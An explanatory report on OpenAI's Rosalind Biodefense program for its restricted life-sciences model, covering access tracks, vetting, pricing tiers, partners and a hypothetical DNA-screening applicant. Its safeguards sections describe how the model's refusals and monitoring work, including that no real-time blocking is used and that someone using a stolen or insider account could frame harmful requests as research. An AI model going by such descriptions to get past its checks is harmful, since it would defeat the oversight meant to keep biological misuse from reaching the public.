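# OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program: access, partners and results from May to November 2026

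## The announcement of May 29, 2026 and what it offered

Through its Rosalind Biodefense program, OpenAI pays for outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its restricted AI model for the life sciences. To qualify, developers must pass a review and be working on defenses against biological threats, such as software that spots outbreaks early or checks orders for custom-made DNA. OpenAI launched the program in a post titled *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In the same post, it opened GPT-Rosalind to selected U.S. government and allied partners under a separate arrangement with its own request form.

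The post is dated May 29, 2026, and the trade magazine R&D World covered the launch that day in Buntz (2026), *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*. Six days later OpenAI published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which also dates the announcement to May. The program is sometimes dated to November 2026, which seems to be a mistake. A copy of the post stored on November 16 has the same May date, title and section headings, and no separate November announcement has turned up. On November 10 the program was also absent from the lists in OpenAI's *Product News and Updates*, which went back to October 21, and OpenAI's *Research*, which went back to October 26. The company's autumn news about the model itself included making GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11 and publishing a safety report on a new version, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6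 System Card Addendum* (2026), on October 30.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, six weeks before the biodefense program. The name honors Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes it as a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering) for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. Scientists can use it to pull together published evidence, query specialist databases, interpret DNA and protein sequences, plan experiments and analyze the results.

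The model began as a product for the drug industry, and biodefense came later as a second use. The first customers OpenAI named included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research institute. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI argued for the model on the grounds that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a biological target to U.S. approval, and that only one in ten drugs entering clinical trials is approved.

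The April tests, none of which involved biodefense tasks, gave good but uneven results. On LABBench2, a benchmark of research tasks such as finding papers, using databases and designing laboratory protocols, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's general models, on 6 of 11 tasks. The largest gain was in molecular cloning, where the model had to design the DNA and enzymes needed to copy a stretch of genetic material. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, also tested the model's ability to predict function from RNA sequences and generate new ones, using unpublished sequences that could not have been in its training data. Compared with 57 past scores from human experts, the model ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on generation. Those ranks come from the best of ten submissions, so a single attempt would probably have ranked lower.

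There was less evidence from physical experiments. Buntz judged that the most concrete laboratory result OpenAI had made public by May came from a different model. In February, OpenAI and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory driven by GPT-5 had cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis (making proteins without living cells) by about 40%. Buntz added that robots, access to the literature and human sample preparation all contributed, so the figure measures the whole setup more than the model.

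When OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, there was decent evidence that its model was skilled at drug-discovery work, but little public evidence either way about its ability to detect outbreaks or screen for threats. OpenAI released the next version of the model five days later (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026).

### Dual use and the "High" grade

OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind because biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. Researchers designing a vaccine study how a virus enters cells and which mutations let it escape antibodies. Someone who wanted a more dangerous virus would study the same things. DNA screening has this problem too, since building a program that recognizes dangerous sequences requires some understanding of what makes them dangerous.

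In its June action plan, OpenAI defines biological threats as natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse that could harm people, agriculture or ecosystems. Misuse includes the misuse of "enabling information" as well as of biological agents. An AI model that explains biology well is a source of such information, so the definition covers OpenAI's own products.

OpenAI grades this danger under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. In the version adopted in April 2025, a model rates "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model. The next grade up, "Critical", is for models that could, among other things, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of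 threat.

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. It can operate a computer to carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI applied the grade as a precaution, saying at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice that much.

Since then, the grade has meant several layers of protection. OpenAI lists tests for dangerous capabilities, more careful model behavior on dual-use requests, monitoring of use with enforcement against abusers, red teaming (in which experts try to break the safeguards) and tighter security. It also works with outside organizations, including two government bodies, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

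Safeguards like these can get in the way of defenders. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may type nearly the same question, and a cautious model may be unable to tell them apart from the text. Under trusted access, the decision to help depends partly on who is asking. The developer gives the model only to organizations whose identity, purpose and security it has reviewed, and can revoke their access. OpenAI has run GPT-Rosalind this way from the start. In April it accepted only qualified business customers in the United States and asked them for legitimate research with a public benefit, internal controls against misuse, and secure systems limited to approved users.

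### Two offers in one post

On May 29 OpenAI extended that arrangement in two directions.

| | Developer program | Government and allied access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Qualified academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and company teams, worldwide | Selected U.S. government and allied partners with approved public-health and biodefense missions |
| What OpenAI provides | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind, plus launch support | Trusted access to GPT-Rosalind |
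| Kinds of work | Epidemiological modeling, early detection, screening, preparedness, non-pharmaceutical interventions | Early-warning systems, outbreak-response planning, diagnostics, preparedness, medical countermeasures |

Epidemiological modeling simulates how a disease spreads through a population. Non-pharmaceutical interventions are measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as masks, better ventilation or closing schools. Screening includes checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences and checking whether the customers who place them have dangerous purposes. A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic for use against a biological threat.

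The work listed for the two tracks overlaps more than the table shows. In its application form, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI also invites developers to work on medical countermeasures and on biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring for signs of disease. The tracks differ mainly in who applies and on what terms.

Press accounts tended to blur the difference between what OpenAI offered developers and what it offered governments. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* named governments as the beneficiaries in its headline, and the Miami Herald reported that both developers and government partners would get free access. OpenAI said it would sponsor access for developers, and its application form specified free use through the API, the interface that lets a developer's own software call the model. It offered government partners trusted access without specifying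 who would pay. The difference may have mattered little in practice in May, since OpenAI's published prices for GPT-Rosalind did not take effect until October 5.

"Launch support" is vaguer, since OpenAI did not define it in the post. On the form, applicants give a rough budget and explain what they could accomplish at different levels of funding, as they might in a grant application. But the only support OpenAI specifies on the form is free use of the model, and it made no public promise of cash.

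OpenAI wrote that the program aimed to help create products and interventions, and "not only to accelerate life sciences research in the abstract". Teams could request GPT-Rosalind to improve an application they had already built, or propose a new one. OpenAI said it was especially interested in projects where AI could improve the speed, quality or scale of defensive research. Its examples were literature synthesis, help with designing protocols, model-building, data harmonization (making records kept in different formats compatible), simulation, decision support and scientific communication.

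Most of that is desk work, and much of it carries no special danger. A model that reconciles case counts from a dozen health departments, for example, is of little use to an attacker. Protocol design is riskier because working step-by-step laboratory procedures are a large part of what a novice lacks. The program therefore covers a wide range of risk, and a sensible review would require more of some applicants than of others.

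Qualified developers anywhere in the world could apply to the biodefense program from the start. OpenAI had limited its April commercial offer to the United States and did not open it globally until September 11, more than three months after announcing the biodefense program.

The scope of the government track is less clear, because "allied partners" could mean allied governments or simply friendly organizations. The recipients OpenAI discussed under this heading were Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which belongs to the U.S. Energy Department; the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university laboratory that does much of its work for the government; and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development. None of them was a foreign government, but OpenAI said it was talking to partners abroad and expected to widen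 government access over time.

OpenAI described all this as "defensive acceleration", the policy of speeding up protective technology so that it stays ahead of harmful uses. In its June plan, OpenAI added that the partnerships should produce evidence about how far advanced AI can strengthen biological resilience, and inform the safeguards and rules for its use. The program was therefore partly an experiment, to be judged by its partners' results.

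### The moment in Washington

OpenAI launched the program during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which the World Health Organization had declared a public health emergency on May 17. Buntz notes that no licensed vaccine existed for the strain, Bundibugyo. OpenAI mentioned the outbreak when explaining why it was giving CEPI access.

President Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2027, released in April, would put $1.2 billion into AI at the Energy Department, enough for seven supercomputers at two national laboratories. It would also cut the Department of Health and Human Services by 12.5 percent, take $356 million from the office that prepares for health emergencies, and eliminate the Hospital Preparedness Program. It would not cut that office's work on medical countermeasures or the national stockpile of medical supplies. These were proposals, not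 yet law. If Congress had adopted them as written, public-health agencies would have gained a new analytical tool but lost some of the money and hospital capacity they need to act on its output.

OpenAI was already well established in government by then. Buntz lists a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department, deployments at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, and a deal to distribute its models through AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud service reserved for sensitive government work. With Los Alamos, OpenAI was exploring the use of AI to design proteins and catalysts, and in particular whether AI could alter a biological structure while keeping or improving its function. The government track therefore built on existing relationships, at least with the laboratories. OpenAI's work with health agencies was newer. It told Buntz that it was moving to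 bring public-health-focused federal agencies on board, which suggests that they were not yet using the model on launch day.

OpenAI also said that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on its approach. The Miami Herald reported the briefings as fact, but Buntz attributes them to OpenAI, speaking on background. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches biodefense program*, which summarizes an exclusive by the news site Axios, also cites OpenAI as the source. A briefing shows that officials knew of the plan, but not whether they approved or changed it.

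A little over a week before the launch, President Trump postponed an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The order would have set up a federal review of the most capable AI models before their developers released them. Buntz writes that with this process shelved, OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access in biology.

The government's hands-off stance held for GPT-Rosalind but not for OpenAI's next general model, GPT-5.6. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios, which relied on a single unnamed source, called it the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. For a few weeks,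 the White House wanted a say in who got GPT-5.6 first, while OpenAI ran the review that decided which laboratories, companies and agencies could use GPT-Rosalind.

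## Who gets access, and how the terms changed by November 2026

OpenAI's descriptions of how it reviews GPT-Rosalind users are spread across application forms, a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards), a policy plan and a help page. The documents from May and June explain fairly well how the company meant to choose and monitor users. By November it had reorganized access to the model around new tiers and prices, but had said almost nothing about where biodefense developers fit in.

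### Applying for sponsored use

As of June, OpenAI's application form for Rosalind Biodefense had fourteen questions, with written answers of up to 2,500 characters each. Six were about the project, three about the support the applicant wanted, two about the team, two about responsible use and biosecurity, and one about security. Applicants had to explain the problem, why AI would be useful for it, what they would build or study, and what success would look like.

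OpenAI also asked applicants how they would make their findings available, and it expected every team to license or distribute its work "for maximal public benefit and sharing". Applicants with a clear plan for this would get priority. The wording doesn't require open-source code, so a company could presumably license a tool to health agencies on generous terms and keep the code private. A company that planned to withhold its findings would start at a disadvantage.

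OpenAI reviews proposals on a rolling basis. It gives no detailed feedback on rejected proposals, but teams can revise and resubmit them. The form listed no closing date, number of places or length of sponsorship. The lack of a stated length matters most to teams that want to run a service such as an outbreak monitor, which needs the model every day for years, whereas a literature review might need it for a month or two.

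Ordinary customers used a different form, OpenAI's *Request access*, which in July mainly covered the applicant's organization. OpenAI spelled out the conditions it had set in April and gave strengthening biodefense as one example of beneficial research. The organization needed channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. It also had to remove users promptly when they no longer needed the model. The person who submitted the form then had to pass a government ID check and supply basic business information.

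Sponsored developers probably face the same organizational tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on June 3, sets out one standard for all approved customers, which closely resembles the one on that form. OpenAI also puts applicants outside government through business verification and compliance screening to confirm that they are who they claim to be.

Those checks should be good at exposing a shell company or a false name, but they are much weaker against a malicious employee of a legitimate laboratory. OpenAI leaves much of that problem to its customers, who must give each user the least access the work requires, train new users and run their own controls against insiders.

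### The government route

Government teams apply through a separate pathway, Government Trusted Access. In its June action plan, OpenAI wrote that the pathway would focus on "bounded mission work", authorized users, strong data protections and expert review of scientific outputs produced with the model's help. "Bounded" presumably means that an agency gets the model only for a defined task. For example, a health agency might use it to interpret wastewater samples during an outbreak, with access limited to named analysts.

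The expert review is mainly a check on scientific quality. Elsewhere in the plan, OpenAI favors partners who can validate the model's outputs themselves, so many of the reviewers will probably be the agency's own scientists. They would keep the agency from acting on errors the model states confidently. They might also notice misuse, but OpenAI relies on its monitoring to catch that.

OpenAI's system card listed the approved purposes as biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefense. Its examples included support for biological threat assessment, which is sensitive because analysts have to consider what an adversary could do. Most other government uses, such as planning hospital capacity or comparing diagnostic tests, involve far less sensitive biology.

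The plan's one explicit exclusion is using OpenAI's model to design, plan, optimize, conduct or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in Executive Order 14292. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Under the order, which President Trump signed in May 2025, such research is dangerous if it could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, with significant consequences for society.

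OpenAI put this exclusion in a footnote to its passage on early-warning systems, but the footnote refers to "approved uses" in general, so it seems to cover the whole plan, including the work of sponsored developers. It also covers "any successor U.S. government framework". If a later administration redefined dangerous research, the limits would change for sponsored teams both inside and outside the United States.

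Some defensive work comes close to what the exclusion covers. A vaccine team may want to know which mutations would let a virus escape antibodies. Predicting them on a computer is ordinary vaccine research, but planning an experiment to put them into a live virus could fall under the exclusion. The plan gives no examples of how OpenAI would decide such cases.

It is also unclear who counts as a government applicant. In the system card, OpenAI reserved the pathway for "select government entities", but two of the three recipients it discussed under the government heading in May, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the vaccine funder CEPI, are not government bodies. There is no public information on whether they also went through the business checks.

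### Safeguards on the June model

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-5.5, its flagship model at the time, and gave it looser limits in biology. In the system card, OpenAI described four safeguards for the release: vetting, boundaries trained into the model, monitoring with the power to revoke access, and security requirements in customers' contracts. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group approved the plan. OpenAI treats vetting as the primary safeguard, and the design of the other three makes sense only if vetting mostly works.

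GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses a narrower range of requests than GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. A virologist who asks why a culture keeps failing should therefore get a full answer, even where a more cautious model would hold back.

OpenAI did not loosen the limits on hacking, and the model still refuses requests for malware, stolen passwords and similar help, as GPT-5.5 does. Keeping these limits is sensible because a laboratory can show in its review why it needs to ask about viruses without showing any need for malware.

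OpenAI argues that the model should refuse less often so that it is more useful for legitimate advanced research than the public versions of ChatGPT. The company relies on vetting to tell researchers from attackers, and it wants the model to answer users who pass.

The weakness is that the model gives the same answers to anyone using an approved account. Someone who steals a scientist's password, or an approved scientist who intends harm, can phrase requests as ordinary research. The limits trained into the model will stop such a user only if the request reveals the harmful purpose.

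On its more widely available flagship models, OpenAI also uses system-level classifiers, which are filters separate from the model that can block an unsafe answer in real time. It chose not to use automatic real-time blocking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The card contains no separate explanation, but the likely reason is the same as for the refusals, which is that a laboratory studying dangerous biology would constantly trigger a filter that looks for it.

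OpenAI still uses classifiers for monitoring, combining their output with signs of unusual behavior by an account or organization, information from the customer and, "where available", review by specialists. It looks for weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorized access and use that no longer fits the customer's approved purpose. When something looks wrong, it can ask the customer for an explanation, require security fixes, or narrow or revoke access.

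If OpenAI monitors answers without blocking any, a harmful answer reaches the user before anyone reviews it, and OpenAI cannot take it back. That may be tolerable when an attacker would need help with many steps over weeks, because OpenAI can cut off help with the later ones. It is worse when a single answer contains the critical information.

OpenAI writes in the card that its review process varies with the deployment and the information available. It sells some business customers Zero Data Retention, under which it does not store their prompts or the model's answers. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an OpenAI help page updated around November 1, states that approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself switch this on. Investigators would probably have less to examine if a customer obtained it separately.

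The contract requires customers to identify users reliably, maintain administrator controls, match access to each person's role, and have a process for removing people who no longer need the model. The card summarizes these duties but does not quote the contract. OpenAI has published the full terms of a related program, which give an idea of what such a contract can involve.

That program is for biology research with OpenAI's mainline models, which are less specialized than GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, as it stood in September, requires a customer to have channels for reporting misconduct, baseline controls against insiders and a named person who oversees access. The customer must tell OpenAI of any suspected unauthorized access or misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend the customer at its sole discretion, without a refund. The customer must also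 cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

GPT-Rosalind is the stronger model in biology, so it probably doesn't come with lighter duties. This is an inference, and sponsored biodefense teams could have negotiated different terms. OpenAI doesn't say in these documents how many applicants it has rejected, how many accounts it has investigated or how many customers it has cut off, so outsiders can't judge how strict the system is in practice.

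### Commitments in the action plan

On June 4, the day after the system card, OpenAI published the action plan, which made Rosalind Biodefense part of a longer agenda. OpenAI committed to strengthening biological resilience, widening trusted access for defenders, developing safeguards alongside capabilities, working with institutions that can test and use the tools, and sharing evidence. The plan has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets.

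The five actions that follow describe more specifically the work OpenAI wants to support. The first is trusted access, with Rosalind Biodefense as "one early pathway". The second is medical countermeasures, where OpenAI prefers projects whose expert partners can check the model's suggestions and pursue the good ones. OpenAI asks governments to name priority threats, pay for places to test results and strengthen manufacturing.

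The third action concerns early warning. One possible use is metagenomic sequencing, in which laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, instead of testing for a particular germ. OpenAI also mentions spotting anomalies across different kinds of data and combining clinical, agricultural and environmental signals. It says this work should strengthen existing surveillance institutions, not displace them.

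The fourth action covers diagnostics, preparedness and response, including better respirators and cleaner indoor air as well as software. OpenAI suggests trying the tools in preparedness exercises, with clear measures of whether readiness improves. An agency could run the same exercise with and without the model to see whether its staff made better decisions sooner with it. This would be more informative than asking them what they thought of the software.

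Under the fifth action, OpenAI promises to measure both harms and benefits, and to publish high-level findings where this does not reveal dangerous information. It also says it will continue to support independent evaluations. The plan calls for measurements that can "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress". This is probably the plan's most useful sentence for anyone judging the program later, because it commits OpenAI to a higher standard than announcing that a partner has started using the model.

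The plan did clarify that trusted institutions would be able to use GPT-Rosalind "and future life-sciences models" for biodefense. In June this seemed to mean that partners would simply move to each new version, but OpenAI later divided the model into tiers, which made that less certain.

### Changes from June to November

Most of OpenAI's changes in these months applied to GPT-Rosalind's customers in general. Only the action plan and the government pathway were specific to biodefense.

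| Date in 2026 | Change | Who was mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 released, with its system card | All approved customers; the card also describes the government pathway |
| June 4 | Five-part biodefense action plan | Biodefense developers and government partners |
| August | Rosalind Workbench, a workspace with scientific tools | Life scientists in general |
| September 11 | End of the research preview | Customers in general |
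| October 5 | Published prices take effect | Paying customers; free use becomes more valuable |
| October 15 | Rosalind Academic Plan | Academic labs at U.S. universities |
| October 30 | GPT-Rosalind-6 system card | Organizations seeking the newest model |
| By about November 1 | Research and Discovery tiers on the help page | Institutional customers; effect on biodefense teams not stated |

Ordinary customers outside the United States could get access from June, when OpenAI opened the research preview to eligible organizations worldwide. It announced the change in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, its post about the updated model, and also offered an OpenAI-run workspace to qualified organizations that had no Enterprise account. On September 11, OpenAI added a note to the post announcing that the model was leaving preview. Biodefense developers gained little from either step,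 since their program had been open worldwide from the start.

Rosalind Workbench is a set of research tools inside ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's software for coding and other computer work. According to the help page, OpenAI launched it with workflows for checking sequencing data and for RNA sequencing, which measures how active different genes are. Scientists don't need approval for GPT-Rosalind to use it. A biodefense team might find it useful, but the launch workflows did not include metagenomic sequencing, the method OpenAI had singled out for early warning.

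The prices that took effect on October 5 mattered more, because they made free use a real subsidy for sponsored developers. It is still unclear from the published documents whether an agency on the government pathway pays the standard rates, a negotiated price or nothing.

Agencies also had fewer ways to get GPT-Rosalind than to get OpenAI's other products. As of November, the model was not available through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using AI models. It was therefore doubtful that OpenAI's existing deal to distribute models through Amazon's government cloud would help an agency get GPT-Rosalind.

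The Academic Plan created a second subsidized route. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, posted on October 15, offered eligible labs sponsored access for life-sciences research of any kind. According to the help page, the plan is open only to labs at U.S. universities, the lab's leader must apply, and the plan doesn't cover API use. It would suit a U.S. virology group that wants to read papers and analyze data in ChatGPT. A group that wants to connect the model to an automatic disease monitor would need Rosalind Biodefense or a paid agreement, as would any university outside the United States.

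The largest change was the split into two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI describes Discovery as the tier for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analyzing data, writing code, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work". An organization with Discovery approval has to pass another review to move up to Research.

Discovery customers use the existing 5.5 model, with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research customers get. OpenAI does not describe those safeguards on the help page, so Discovery users cannot assume that the light restrictions in the June system card still apply to them, even though the model is the same.

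Research customers can use GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research, and those in a limited set of approved organizations can also use GPT-6 Rosalind Research. The latter appears to be GPT-Rosalind-6, the model in the system card that OpenAI published in October, a day or two before it updated the help page. The card still lists trust-based access among the safeguards, but it has a chapter on "model behavior and system safeguards" where the June card had one on "model-level boundaries". The new heading suggests a larger role for protections outside the model, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI brought back real-time blocking.

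In September, OpenAI promised that all eligible organizations would "continue to get access to the latest Rosalind models". Less than two months later, under the tiers, Discovery customers had to pass a further review to use the latest model. OpenAI could reply that "eligible" now means eligible for the right tier, but customers who read the September note could reasonably have expected access without another review.

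By November there were at least five ways to get GPT-Rosalind, and the published terms were thinnest for the two that concern biodefense.

| Route | Who can apply | Who pays | API use | Model or tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide | OpenAI | Yes | Tier not stated |
| Government Trusted Access | Selected government and allied partners | Not stated | Not stated | Tier not stated |
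| Research | Eligible organizations with Enterprise or Business agreements | Customer | With separate approval | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 version for a limited set |
| Discovery | Eligible organizations with Enterprise or Business agreements | Customer | With separate approval | Rosalind 5.5 with extra safeguards |
| Academic Plan | Labs at U.S. universities | OpenAI | No | Tier not stated |

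The missing tier could matter in practice. Discovery would probably be enough for a team that models the spread of influenza or cleans up hospital data. A team designing an antibody against a dangerous virus might well need Research, because its ordinary questions could trigger the Discovery safeguards. If OpenAI placed all sponsored developers in Discovery, the program would still cover much of the work advertised in May, but sponsored laboratory scientists would get a more restricted tool than a drug company with Research approval.

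The program was still on offer on November 18, when OpenAI's *Rosalind*, the main product page, listed it separately and described it as support for "trusted developers and public-health teams". The help page, which explains the other routes in detail, did not mention it, so a biodefense team that started there would find directions only to the institutional agreements and the Academic Plan.

### A DNA-screening company applies

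A hypothetical company with ten employees sells screening software to DNA manufacturers. When a customer orders DNA, the software compares its sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. Someone must review each doubtful match and decide whether to fill the order. The company wants GPT-Rosalind to read the research on the matched gene and draft an assessment for the reviewer.

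On paper, the company is a good fit because OpenAI invites small companies to apply and named screening among the program's purposes in May. The company can measure success by how many dangerous test sequences it catches, how many harmless orders it holds up and how long each decision takes. It can also explain why AI is useful, since a small staff would take a long time to read the literature on hundreds of obscure genes.

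To meet the sharing requirement, the company could offer a free version to small DNA manufacturers and publish its overall error rates. Publishing every sequence its software missed would be unwise, because an attacker could use the list as a guide. On the form, OpenAI encourages teams to share findings early, but in the action plan it makes an exception for dangerous information. A careful applicant would explain which results it will publish and which it will give only to other screening companies.

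Security could be a heavier burden. If the June system card applies, the company needs to control who uses the model, promptly remove access for people who leave and have some protection against its own insiders. A large drug maker already has staff for this. In a company of ten, the person who administers the accounts may also write the software and review the orders, so it is hard to have one employee check another.

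The company should also describe its testing plans in the application. It may want to try disguised versions of dangerous sequences to find gaps in its software, which is normal for a screening developer but can look like an attempt to evade screening. OpenAI compares what customers do with the purposes it approved, so a test explained in the application should be easier to defend if the monitors flag it. The model may still refuse some requests.

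OpenAI's published rules differ on where in its business a company with an approved project can run the model. On its help page, OpenAI permits API use for approved "internal research tools, workflows, and applications". It rules out customer-facing products and external commercial applications "at this time", and forbids customers to give outsiders access to the model through a product, API, agent or service.

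The safest design is to use GPT-Rosalind only during development. Employees could use it to summarize what is known about particular genes, help write code and suggest test cases. They would check the results and build them into ordinary screening software that never contacts the model. This seems to fit the rule on internal use, because manufacturers would buy a better product without gaining access to GPT-Rosalind.

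The company's own analysts could instead consult the model when a manufacturer sends them a doubtful order, and the manufacturer would see only the analyst's decision. The rule is harder to apply here because, although only authorized staff would use the model, they would use it to deliver a paid service, which OpenAI might regard as an external commercial application.

The published rule would plainly forbid the software from instead sending each doubtful order to GPT-Rosalind automatically and showing the manufacturer the answer. Yet OpenAI seemed to have something close to this in mind when it wrote in the launch post of applying AI to "operationalized biodefense tools". It also invited teams with existing applications to explain on the application form how API access could improve them. For a screening tool, the most obvious improvement would be using the model to help with live orders.

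The program may have its own terms that allow this. OpenAI could, for example, approve a particular product for certain DNA manufacturers and require the company to log every request. But no separate usage terms for Rosalind Biodefense are public. The June form included none, and the November help page has no exception for sponsored developers. OpenAI may also have written the help page for paying customers without considering how a biodefense applicant would read it.

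Until OpenAI clarifies this, the company would be wise to get OpenAI's written permission before building a product around live calls to the model. It should also ask how long the free use will last, which tier it will be in and what the company would pay afterwards, because a DNA manufacturer cannot rely on a safety check that stops working when a sponsorship ends.

OpenAI's mainline models might serve as a fallback. The published terms of OpenAI's biology program for those models list biosecurity among the approved uses and do not explicitly ban customer-facing products. But they limit customers to the research activities in their approved applications, so the company would need approval for its live screening service under that program too.

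## What the partners planned and what they have reported

OpenAI named four partners when it launched Rosalind Biodefense. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, whose business resembles that of the hypothetical DNA-screening company, joined as a sponsored developer. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the vaccine funder CEPI joined in the government category. None of the four had results with GPT-Rosalind to report at launch. OpenAI's wording reflected this, but some press coverage made plans sound like work already under way.

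| Partner | Wording in OpenAI's post | Wording in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon | "excited to test" GPT-Rosalind | "using the model" (The Decoder) |
| Livermore | "examining how advanced AI tools can help" | "pairing the model" with supercomputing and simulation (Buntz) |
| APL | "intends to integrate" GPT-Rosalind | "plans to integrate" it (Buntz) |
| CEPI | OpenAI is "extending access" | "applying it" to faster vaccine development (Buntz) |

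By September 10, OpenAI had added no results to the post, which still described the three institutions' work as it had in May. The lack of an update is weak evidence that there were no results, because companies rarely add findings to launch posts. Fourth Eon should eventually publish something, since OpenAI expects sponsored teams to share their work. The institutions on the government route have no equivalent duty to publish.

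### Fourth Eon and screening by function

Conventional screening software flags an order when its sequence is similar enough to a known dangerous one. The method is fast, and flagged orders are easy to check because the reviewer can see which gene matched.

But similarity is only an indirect sign of danger. A protein's function depends on its shape and chemistry, and two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job. AI tools for protein design make it easier to create such pairs. A database also cannot include a toxin nobody has seen yet.

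Function-based screening is meant to predict what the ordered DNA would do. The software translates the DNA into the protein it encodes, and specialized programs then predict the protein's structure, the molecules it would bind and whether it is likely to be toxic. Each prediction is uncertain, so the last step is to weigh them together and decide whether the order needs a closer look.

Gary Abel, Fourth Eon's co-founder and chief scientist, argues for this approach in *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, a paper he wrote with Alexanian and other colleagues. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology lists him as first author, with his surname spelled "Able". In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the think tank CSIS expects list-based screening to fail over time against agents generated with AI. It wants the U.S. government to plan a standard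 system that sorts orders into risk tiers by function, which it thinks could also reduce the burden on industry.

Sequence matching isn't obsolete yet, however. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four programs that had recent patches against AI-redesigned proteins. Two exceeded the standard in U.S. screening guidance, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other approaches. For now, function prediction makes the most sense as a second check on orders that sequence matching handles badly.

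Other tools, not GPT-Rosalind, would probably make the basic predictions. In OpenAI's launch post, Abel described "AI-native" screening systems that analyze sequences and write detailed threat assessments. *Fourth Eon Biosecurity*, a page from the research training program MATS, advertises projects that Abel would supervise. In one, a fellow would build AI agents that run computational biology tools and combine the outputs into a risk assessment. For example, an agent might analyze an unknown DNA sequence in several rounds to find its most likely function. Another project would combine predictions of structure, binding, function and toxicity. A general reasoning model such as GPT-Rosalind could coordinate the work in either project, but these are only outlines, and MATS doesn't specify which model Fourth Eon would use.

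Suppose a customer orders a gene that matches nothing in the database. One program predicts that its protein has the same overall shape as a family that includes toxins, while another finds only weak signs that it would bind to human cells. GPT-Rosalind could read the literature on that family, find that most of its members are harmless, and check whether the ordered protein has the parts that make the others toxic. It would then draft a note for the reviewer with the evidence on each side.

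This would save the reviewer time, but a well-written assessment, unlike a similarity score, looks like a considered judgment even when the model has misread a paper. Fourth Eon would have to test both whether the model is usually right and whether reviewers catch its mistakes.

No Fourth Eon result with GPT-Rosalind has turned up so far. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Amanfu, 2026), an independent project published in April, suggests what one could look like. Amanfu combined two existing AI models, one trained on proteins and one on DNA, to recognize toxins by function. The combination caught 85.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100. Amanfu presents it as a supplement to today's screening.

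Dangerous orders are rare, so even at those rates most flagged orders would be harmless. If a manufacturer received 10,000 orders and 10 were dangerous, a screen with the same rates would catch eight or nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about one flagged order in thirteen would be dangerous, and the real share would probably be much lower. Someone has to clear all the others, and a model that writes good assessments could help most with that work.

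Fourth Eon could measure this by giving reviewers the same test orders with and without GPT-Rosalind's assessments and comparing their accuracy and speed. A useful result might be that reviewers cleared false alarms in half the time without missing more of the dangerous orders. The test should also include a cheaper general model, because the restricted one is worth using only if it does better.

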